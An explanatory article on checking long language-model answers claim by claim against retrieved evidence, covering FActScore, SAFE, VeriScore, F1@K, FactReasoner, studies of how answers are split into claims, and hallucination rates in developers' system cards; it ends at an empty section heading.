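# Checking long AI answers claim by claim against retrieved sources

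## What does it mean to check part of an open-ended answer?

Claim-level fact-checking tests long answers written by a language model, an AI system that produces text. A program splits the answer into short statements, searches for evidence on each one and judges whether the evidence supports it. The method is meant for requests that have no answer key, such as writing a biography or a briefing on a proposed policy. Nobody can mark such an answer right or wrong as a whole, but many of its statements can be looked up.

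Checking claims one by one comes from journalism, where fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact publish verdicts on individual statements. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a large-scale test for software. Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) then applied claim-by-claim scoring to biographies written by language models.

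### Why more computing needs a check

Some tasks can be checked automatically. A calculator can check a sum, and a set of tests can show fairly reliably whether a program works. On such tasks, a user can get better results by using more computing when the model answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes two basic ways to do this, which can be combined. The model can write several answers to the same prompt, here called drafts, and a selector picks one. Or the model can work in sequence, with each step building on or revising the one before.

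Extra attempts can help a lot when there are tests to check them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that one model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with a single attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts each. The tests identified which attempt worked. The paper also reports that when there was no automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among attempts stopped improving after several hundred.

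In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) explains the gap by writing the chance of success as the chance that at least one draft is correct, multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a correct draft when there is one. More drafts raise the first chance but may not raise the second. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model's drafts included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the same drafts stayed near 43%.

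The ceiling can be worked out. Suppose each draft is correct with probability p, and a selector accepts correct drafts at rate t and wrong drafts at rate f. It then submits one of the accepted drafts at random. For N independent drafts, Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct one is

S(N) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = t × p and s = a + f × (1 − p).

As N grows, S(N) approaches a / s, the share of accepted drafts that are correct. If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, ten drafts include a correct one 97% of the time, but the submitted draft is correct only about 66% of the time, and generating a thousand drafts would not raise that figure. Lowering f to 0.05 would raise the limit to about 89%. Past a certain point, improving the selector helps more than adding drafts.

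Better selectors recover some of the loss. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled attempts from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of computer tasks. They calculated that a perfect selector would solve 98.9% of the benchmark. An ordinary scoring model gave two attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. The paper's finer-grained scoring method reached 86.5% on the benchmark.

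Open-ended text is harder still. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew up to 64 answers per prompt from three small models, grouped them by meaning and returned the most typical answer from the largest group. This raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 points, but it raised quality on open-ended prompts by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, because nearly all the answers to a prompt fell into one group. They did not fact-check the answers, however. Two biographies that differ only in a birth date would probably fall into the same group, so the grouped answers may have differed in ways that a search could have caught.

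Revising an answer poses a similar difficulty. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) let models and people revise their own first answers without new information. On multiple-choice mathematics, the models' second answers were no better than fresh samples. When guessing the star rating behind a film review, all five main models got worse, with errors growing by 5% to 29%, while the human annotators improved by 17.8% on average. Those five models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Tao and colleagues saw the same pattern in two GPT-5 series models.

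Neither of those tasks calls for a long factual answer. *FinLFQA* (2025) comes closer, with long answers to financial questions, and there too every model it tested did worse after revising on its own feedback. One small model improved when a much larger model supplied the feedback, but an even smaller one could not use it. Results were mixed in *From Harm to Help* (2025), where repeated refinement on general prompts raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 66.64 to 68.40 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 51.72 to 48.20. The paper's explanation is that refinement works best when there are objective errors to find and fix, as in mathematics.

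*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) calls the ability to judge an answer's correctness crucial to correcting it. For a biography or a briefing, that judgment has to rely largely on sources outside the model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists search engines and Wikipedia among the possible sources.

### Taking an answer apart

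Long answers are split up for checking because a search engine can return a page about one statement in a briefing, but not a judgment of whether the whole briefing is good. Even a sentence is often too large a unit. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If an answer passed only when every fact was supported, an answer with two thirds of its facts supported would score zero, the same as an answer with one tenth supported.

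A *claim* is a short statement, taken from an answer, that can be true or false by itself. *Evidence* is the text that a search retrieves for a claim. The *judge* is the model that takes a claim and its evidence and returns a verdict. A claim is *supported* if the evidence backs it. The *checker* is the whole system that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence and runs the judge.

Suppose the council of Calder Bay, an invented town, asks a model whether to charge cars for entering the centre, and the answer contains this paragraph:

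> Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in March 2019. Many residents were unhappy at first. The charge is the most sensible transport policy of the past decade. Traffic in the centre fell by 14% in the first year, so a charge would also cut traffic in Calder Bay. Calder Bay should start with a low fee and raise it after twelve months.

| Statement | Kind | What a search can settle |
|---|---|---|
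| Eastmere's charge began in March 2019 | Fact | All of it, if a council notice or news report gives the date |
| Many residents were unhappy at first | Vague statement | Whether complaints or a poll exist, but not how many people count as "many" |
| The charge is the most sensible policy of the decade | Opinion | Who shares the opinion |
| Traffic fell by 14% in the first year | Fact | All of it, if someone published a count |
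| A charge would also cut traffic in Calder Bay | Inference | The traffic figure it starts from, and what happened in similar towns |
| Calder Bay should start low and raise the fee | Recommendation | Facts behind the advice, such as what other towns charged |

Only two of the six statements are plain lookups. The vague one is hard even for people to check. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts verified claims from AI answers about the news, and much of their disagreement came from how strictly to read the wording. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over what would establish "most".

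Some checkers avoid part of the trouble by leaving statements out. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. This method handles inferences badly. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the precedent that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set for later presidents. Splitting that sentence into small facts removes the connection it was written to make. The same would happen in Calder Bay, where a checker could confirm the start date and the 14% fall, but the council would still not know whether a charge suits its own roads.

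Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because that combination comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. A policy briefing fits all three less well. For example, the method gives the month Eastmere's charge began the same weight as the traffic figure, though the month hardly affects the council's decision.

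### Supported, true and useful

A claim is "supported" relative to a particular text. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement s as attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately don't judge whether s is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. If a press release gives the wrong traffic figure for Eastmere, and the search returns only that press release, the 14% claim is supported even though it is false.

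A true claim can also fail because the search found nothing on it. The guidelines for FEVER use the example of the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. The sentence doesn't refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough info". *LLMpedia* (2026) has a similar rule for its judge, that evidence cannot refute a claim about something it never mentions. *ElementCheck* (2026) also labels a claim "not enough evidence" when one source supports part of it and another contradicts that part.

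Many checkers reduce all this to two labels. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and was inconclusive for 135. The researchers then merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims had evidence against them. *EAVer* (2026) also instructs its judge to count unconfirmed claims as unsupported. The judge can skip the search for groups of claims it is highly confident about, in which case a "supported" label rests on the model's memory.

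NewsBench has the opposite default. Its raters mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and they give ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt. If the web has no evidence for or against a claim, that claim lowers an answer's score under Song and colleagues' method but not under NewsBench's, so percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

A claim can be supported and true without being useful. For example, "Eastmere has a town centre" would not help the council. Statements like this are filler claims. Min and colleagues found them in the answers of PerplexityAI, a search-based system, which often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Usefulness is hard to measure, so researchers often count something easier. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) measures helpfulness by the number of supported claims, up to a target. This is a *proxy score*,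 a measurable score used in place of the quality one wants. It penalises an answer that avoids error by saying almost nothing, but filler claims raise it as much as useful ones do.

### What the verdicts are for

Researchers can use the verdicts to grade models. Min and colleagues automatically scored 6,500 biographies from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 with human annotators. More recently, Wilde and colleagues graded four models on 3,135 prompts, mostly about politics and current events. Their checker marked 4.3% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.7's answers as false, but 41.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim, since an average answer made 17. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 0.85% and 8.9%. The rate per claim may be useful for comparing models, but the rate per answer is more relevant to someone about to rely on a single answer.

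The other use is to improve an answer before anyone reads it. A model can use the verdicts to correct or remove statements, or the verdicts can help to choose among several drafts. This use requires a more accurate judge. When a researcher averages over thousands of answers, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out, but in a single answer, wrongly accepting a claim leaves a falsehood in place and wrongly rejecting one may remove something true.

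It is hard to find out how often a judge makes such mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that tasks without a clear right answer also lack an independent standard for exposing what a judge misses, and it counts long-form claim verification among them. To get around this, the paper used tasks with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. It did not run the experiment on claim verification.

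## How does a checker turn a long answer into a score?

Most checkers produce a score in four steps. A model splits the answer into claims, a search finds evidence for each one, a judge compares the claim with the evidence, and a formula combines the verdicts. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, three designs from 2023 and 2024, established most of the details of this process, and newer systems still build on them. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) starts from VeriScore because it suits a wider range of subjects than the other two.

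### FActScore and Wikipedia

Min and colleagues first had people do the checking. They asked three AI systems to each write biographies of the same 183 people, all of whom have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the facts in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

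Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It uses InstructGPT's list of facts without revising it and retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact. It then prompts a language model with the passages, the fact and the words "True or False?", and the verdict is whichever of the two answers the model rates as more probable. Human annotators judged 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies to be supported. Adding the passages to the prompt brought ChatGPT's estimate much closer to that figure, from 82% when it judged from memory to 47.6%.

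An answer's score is its number of supported facts divided by its total number of facts. A model's score is the average over its answers, so it depends on which responses are included. FActScore leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of prompts and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT almost never declined and scored 42.5%. If each refusal had counted as zero, the scores would have been 50.0% and 42.3%, and the gap would have shrunk from 16 points to 8.

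Irrelevant facts stay in the total and count as failures. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, but without the irrelevant facts it would have scored about 85%.

Averaging scores across answers can also give short answers more influence. Suppose one answer has 9 supported facts out of 10 and another has 20 out of 40. The average of the two scores is 70%, but 58% of the facts are supported (29 of 50). Min and colleagues' formula gives 70%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the score as all supported facts divided by all facts, which would give 58%.

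### SAFE, VeriScore and Google

FActScore extracts facts from one sentence at a time and doesn't replace pronouns with names. Song and colleagues report that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This causes little trouble when the checker already has the right Wikipedia page, but a Google search for the same sentence wouldn't specify whose credits to look for.

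Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to check answers on a wider range of subjects. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE uses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and then adds two steps. The first is *decontextualisation*, in which a model rewrites each claim so that it can be understood without the surrounding text, for example by replacing "He" with "Lanny Flaherty". The model then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Wei and colleagues give "The Nile River is in Egypt" as an example of an irrelevant claim in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. For each remaining claim, SAFE sends several queries to Google, and the model reasons over the results to reach a verdict.

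The same researchers used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. *LongFact Objects*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats, gives LongFact's size as 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Some prompts ask about concepts and others about objects, which include people and places. Song and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues applied SAFE only to answers about objects and compared its verdicts with human ones only on FActScore's biographies.

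The relevance check can remove claims that belong in the answer. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, and the check removed 11% of the 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were relevant. One gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in reply to a question asking for examples of especially beautiful castles. Unlike irrelevant facts in FActScore, removed claims are not counted in the total, so a mistaken removal can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the claim would have passed.

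VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own design, replaces extraction, rewriting and filtering with a single step. A model reads one marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the answer responds to one. It then writes out the verifiable claims in the marked sentence, using the surrounding text to fill in names, dates and places. The number of claims varies widely with the kind of text. VeriScore found about 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, but 0.03 in GPT-4's short stories.

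VeriScore searches Google once per claim, using the claim as the query. The judge sees the title, link and short preview of up to ten results, but not the full pages. It should accept a claim only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. For example, the claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is unsupported if the results confirm that he founded it in 1993 but don't mention where.

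Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and the raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so the comparison did not test the full SAFE system.

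Which claims a checker counts can change the score even when the verdicts stay the same. The paragraph about Eastmere's road charge contained six statements. Suppose the search supports only the start date and the 14% fall in traffic. A checker that counts all six statements gives the paragraph 2/6, or 33%, while one that skips the opinion, the prediction and the recommendation gives it 2/3, or 67%.

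### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore measures only *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. A model can therefore score well by writing very little. In Min and colleagues' tests, two families of small models, Alpaca and Vicuna, scored similarly at the same size, but Alpaca's biographies had about 17 facts each and Vicuna's about 50. Min and colleagues recommended reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

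Wei and colleagues instead put the amount of content into the score itself. Their measure, F1@K, needs a target K for the number of supported claims in an answer. If an answer has T claims and S of them are supported, then

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

P is precision and R is recall. F1@K is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If no claim is supported, the score is zero. VeriScore uses the same formula and averages the scores over all the answers in a subject area.

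Suppose an answer has 18 claims, the evidence supports 15 of them, and K is 20. Precision is 15/18 = 0.83, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1@K is 0.79.

Song and colleagues set the target K to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracted from all the tested models' answers in the same subject area, so K is the same for every question and answer in that area. The table shows how the same 18-claim answer would score under four of their targets.

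| Subject area | K | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations with ChatGPT | 11 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| History questions from Reddit | 21 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 26 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| LongFact | 32 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

It makes some sense to expect more facts from a biography than from a casual conversation. But K also depends on which models the researchers test. If they add several models that write long answers, K rises, and the other models' scores may fall even though their answers haven't changed. Definitions of K can also differ. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower than the median number of all claims. For biographies, a later paper on the FactReasoner checker uses a K of 32, while Song and colleagues use 26. That difference alone would lower the example's score from 0.68 to 0.60.

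The formula also affects which claims are worth adding. As long as S is no greater than K, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Suppose a model adds one more claim, which has probability q of being supported. This raises the expected score if q is greater than S / (T + K), which is half the current score. In the example with K = 20, the threshold is 15/38, or 39%, so adding a claim can raise the expected score even if the claim is more likely to fail than to pass. With K = 10, the answer has already reached the target, and a new claim would need about an 84% chance of being supported to raise the expected score.

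### What the recall term measures

Recall usually means the share of relevant items that a system finds. Calculating it for an answer would require a list of what the answer should contain. F1@K uses no such list, so its recall term measures the amount of supported content up to the target, whatever that content is about.

Min and colleagues give an example of a flaw that this would miss. A short biography of Mary I of England names her parents and says that she lost her place in the line of succession and became queen in 1553. Every fact is supported, but the biography doesn't explain how she returned to the succession and came to the throne. More facts about her father would raise R as much as that explanation would. Similarly, a briefing for Calder Bay could reach full recall with twenty supported claims about Eastmere's ticket machines.

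Extra detail can change which model scores higher. Song and colleagues set K to 4 for FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per answer, of which 74.7% were supported. Claude 3 Haiku made 5.5, of which 72.7% were supported, but it got the higher F1@K. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o's tended to be short and to the point, while Haiku's added background information.

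Splitting an answer more finely can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." If all four were supported, each would add to the count, although three of them repeat part of the fourth. A target based on VeriScore's longer claims would therefore be too easy to reach with SAFE's shorter ones.

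### Weighing claims and evidence together

In all three designs, a judge considers each claim separately and gives a yes-or-no verdict. This works less well when the sources disagree. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steps of splitting, rewriting and searching, but replaces the verdict with a probability calculation.

Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. Each retrieved passage starts at 0.99, or lower if it comes from a less reliable source. A language model labels the relationship between a passage and a claim as support, contradiction or neither, and the probability it gives that label becomes the strength of the relationship. The system combines these numbers to calculate how likely each claim is to be true given all the evidence.

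Marinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that one passage supports with strength 0.8 and another contradicts with strength 0.9. If both passages are certainly true, the weight for the claim being true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight for it being false is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises it to 0.32.

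Now suppose the search finds a third passage that contradicts the second one but is unrelated to the claim. This makes the second passage less credible, and the claim's probability rises to 0.59. FactReasoner counts a claim as supported if its probability is above 0.5, so the third passage changes the verdict to supported. The number of supported claims then goes into the same formulas for precision and F1@K.

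The system has three versions. The simplest compares each claim only with the passages retrieved for it. Another compares each claim with all the passages retrieved for the whole answer. Only the fullest version also compares the passages with each other, as the example requires.

Marinescu and colleagues also propose a score that averages −p × log p over the claims, where p is the probability that a claim is true. They intend a score near zero to indicate a truthful answer, and they state that the score becomes infinite if every claim is certainly false. This appears to be a mistake, because −p × log p approaches zero as p approaches zero, so an answer whose claims were all certainly false would get the same score as one whose claims were all certainly true.

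The FactReasoner paper compares its checker with others, including FActScore and VeriScore, on five sets of prompts and reports large improvements in precision and recall. Only one of the sets, 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, came with human labels. On the other four, a higher score shows that FactReasoner accepted more claims, but not that it was right to accept them.

### Error rates in developers' system cards

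AI developers also use claim-level checks on their own models. OpenAI has published results in several system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. It reports the share of claims that are wrong and calls this the hallucination rate.

OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for GPT-5, gives error rates for models that could search the web while answering. On LongFact's prompts about objects, the rate was 0.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.1% for the older o3 model. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* describes these figures as shares of claims. On FActScore's biographies, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 1.0%. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* puts it at 3.7% without web access.

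Everyday use produced more errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these figures:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column serves some of the same purpose as the recall term in F1@K, without needing a target. gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 while giving nearly as many correct claims. But gpt-5-main gave fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may explain part of its lower rate of answers with a major error.

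A model with an error rate of 4.5% could have a precision below 95.5% under VeriScore, which also penalizes claims that the search can neither confirm nor refute.

OpenAI's own figures are also hard to compare over time. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports that the GPT-5.2 card put the rate of incorrect claims at 0.8% for the new model and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The earlier chart had put GPT-5 Thinking's rate at 4.5%. But the share of GPT-5 Thinking's answers with a major error rose from 4.8% in the earlier chart to 7.3% in the later test. The prompts or the grading had probably changed, since one measure fell while the other rose.

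The most recent claim-level results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update published on 6 August. OpenAI used three sets of difficult prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that call for many facts, one of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and one of hard medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one.

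GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the others. OpenAI warns that the error rates themselves don't reflect ordinary use, because it chose prompts likely to cause errors. It also doesn't explain in its description of the test how the grader divides answers into claims or how often the grader's verdicts match those of human experts.

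The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures how often the model's new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, but gives no claim-level rate. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test.

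## How should an answer be split into claims?

A claim can be too large or too small to check well. If it contains several facts, a failed check doesn't show which one is wrong. A claim with only one fact may lack the name or date the judge needs to identify what it refers to. Adding that information back makes the claim harder to verify and can repeat the same detail across several claims.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". A splitter could keep this as one claim or divide it into three, about the medal, the event and the year. Suppose the sentence describes Mara Lind, an invented athlete who actually won her medal in 1990. Suppose also that her biography contains nine other claims, all supported.

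| Way of splitting | Claims | Supported | Score for the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | Mara Lind was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986 | 0 of 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| Small claims | She was a medallist; her medal came at the European Athletics Championships; her medal came in 1986 | 2 of 3 | 11/12 = 92% |
| Small claims with context restored | Mara Lind was a medallist in 1986; her 1986 medal came at the European Athletics Championships; her medal at those championships came in 1986 | 0 of 3 | 9/12 = 75% |

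The same mistake lowers the biography's score by 10, 8 or 25 points. The small claims locate it best, because only the one about the year fails. However, "She was a medallist" is true of thousands of women, so a judge could accept it based on a page about someone else. Small claims also give more weight to detailed sentences. If Lind had never won a medal, all three small claims would be false and the score would drop to 75%, compared with 90% if the sentence were left undivided.

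Splitters differ widely in the size of claim they produce. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which different splitters averaged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. The gap can be wider for longer texts. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested splitters on answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. FActScore's method produced about 73 claims per answer and VeriScore's produced 28.

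### How much context to add

Gunjal and Durrett set two conditions for rewriting a claim. First, the claim must mean the same by itself as it did in the answer, so it has to identify the right person, event or place. Second, if several rewrites meet the first condition, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. They call this second condition minimality.

The name Ann Jansson doesn't identify one person, but "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does. Adding her birth date and club would identify her too. But many documents about her don't give her birth date, so the longer claim could fail the check even when a document confirms what the answer said.

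Gunjal and Durrett applied these conditions using two GPT-4 Turbo prompts. With the first, the model identifies the main subject of a claim and checks, without looking anything up, whether anyone or anything else shares that name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession. With the second, it adds the detail to the claim.

The test of the method used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person.

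| Claims given to the judge | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims without added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Rewritten with the two-step method | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but the judge still got most of the unsupported claims wrong. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, though it often added too much context. In a human review of 25 claims, the two-step method added the right amount of context to 52%, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple one. Most of the claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt were still ambiguous. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

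In another experiment, Gunjal and Durrett tested how often adding too much to a claim makes it fail. They had a model write articles that supported every fact in an answer except one, then counted the claims that failed only because the rewrite had unnecessarily added that fact. This happened to 9.6% of claims with the simple prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's. The articles were designed to expose the problem, so these figures show how many claims could fail this way, and fewer probably would in practice.

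### Showing the judge both versions

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the judge a small claim and a longer version that includes context. Its prompt tells the judge to verify only the small claim and to use the longer version to understand it.

One example comes from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The small claim was "He began his wrestling career." The longer version wrongly gave another wrestler's name as Guerrera's real name, so the judge rejected it when shown only that version. When shown both versions, the judge accepted the small claim.

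Wanner and colleagues tried several ways of preparing claims from the same biographies, written by 12 language models, and used a small Llama model as the judge each time.

| What the judge saw | Average share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Small claims from an existing splitter | 33.0% |
| Small claims from the new prompt | 35.9% |
| The new prompt's claims with context restored | 47.7% |
| Both versions from the new prompt | 51.6% |
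| Claims split from a sentence after restoring its context, with that sentence alongside | 61.5% |

So the average score nearly doubled without any change to the biographies. When the judge was given the longer version alongside the new prompt's small claims, 16.5% of verdicts changed from unsupported to supported, and only 0.5% changed the other way. Some of these changes were clearly improvements. For example, the judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" until it was given Susan Sarandon's name. But Wanner and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so some of the newly accepted claims may be false.

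Restoring context also creates repeated claims. In one example, two sentences about Quentin Tarantino each produce the claim that he is an American filmmaker. Adding context before splitting gave 45.5 claims per biography, but a filter for repeated facts reduced this to 24.1. The filter also lowered the average score, without the sentence alongside, from 44.6% to 40.9%, so the repeated claims had been raising the score. A few repeated claims remained after filtering.

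### Does splitting help at all?

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) labelled whole texts as supported or unsupported, and compared judging each text whole with splitting it into claims. When they split a text, they scored each claim, combined the scores with a harmonic mean, and labelled the text "supported" if the result was above 0.5.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score about 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to compare statements with documents, and Wice is a third splitting method.

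| Texts and judge | Whole text | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weaker judges and hurts stronger ones, but the figures only partly support this. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest judge of the ChatGPT answers, yet it did slightly better with VeriScore's claims than with the whole text. It did much worse with FActScore's claims, so the choice of splitter mattered too.

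They also examined cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found four types of error. The examples below illustrate these errors using the paragraph about Eastmere's road charge.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted context | "Traffic fell by 14%", without "in the first year" |
| Ambiguity | "The charge began in March 2019", without the name of the town |
| Splitting too far | "Eastmere has a centre" |
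| Changed meaning | "Traffic fell by 14% every year" |

FActScore's method was especially prone to splitting too far, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. Hu and colleagues then had a model check its own claims for these errors and revise them. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's claims from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on whole texts. In that case, poor splitting had caused much of the lost accuracy, and a second pass could repair it.

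They explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A be the judge's accuracy on a text of a given size, e the chance of an error from a single search, and E the combined chance of an error from splitting and several searches. Then

gain from splitting = A(small claims) × (1 − E) − A(whole text) × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 12%. If a weak judge is 65% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on small claims, splitting raises its final accuracy from about 62% to 70%. For a strong judge that is 90% accurate on whole texts and only 93% accurate on small claims, splitting lowers final accuracy from about 86% to 82%.

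Hu and colleagues tested how the effect of splitting changes with the length of the text, though they didn't measure e or E. They built texts of one to nine statements from Bing Chat answers, then had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. Splitting a single statement only lowered F1, which here measures how well the verdicts match human labels. It fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. A moderate amount of splitting helped with long texts. For texts of nine statements, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

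All these tests measure whether the verdict on the whole text is correct. However accurate it is, that verdict can't show which statements failed.

### The best size for each judge

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), Lu, Ziems and colleagues looked for the claim size that suits each judge. They started with single facts from FActScore's data and repeatedly merged them in pairs, producing claims with up to 16 facts. They measured each judge's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts and an older Llama model about pairs. A T5 model trained on FActScore's data was most confident about groups of four.

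Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the judge's confidence increased. They report an average accuracy gain of 12 percentage points, but only for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies.

On ChatGPT's biographies, the judge's confidence rose substantially, but Lu and colleagues call the accuracy gain negligible. The results were worse for claims with four facts, where accuracy with retrieved evidence was 65.2% using the trained splitter and 84.4% using FActScore's. The trained splitter also did worse than the other three splitters tested. Rewarding confidence can evidently make a judge more confident but less accurate.

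### Leaving out text that cannot be checked

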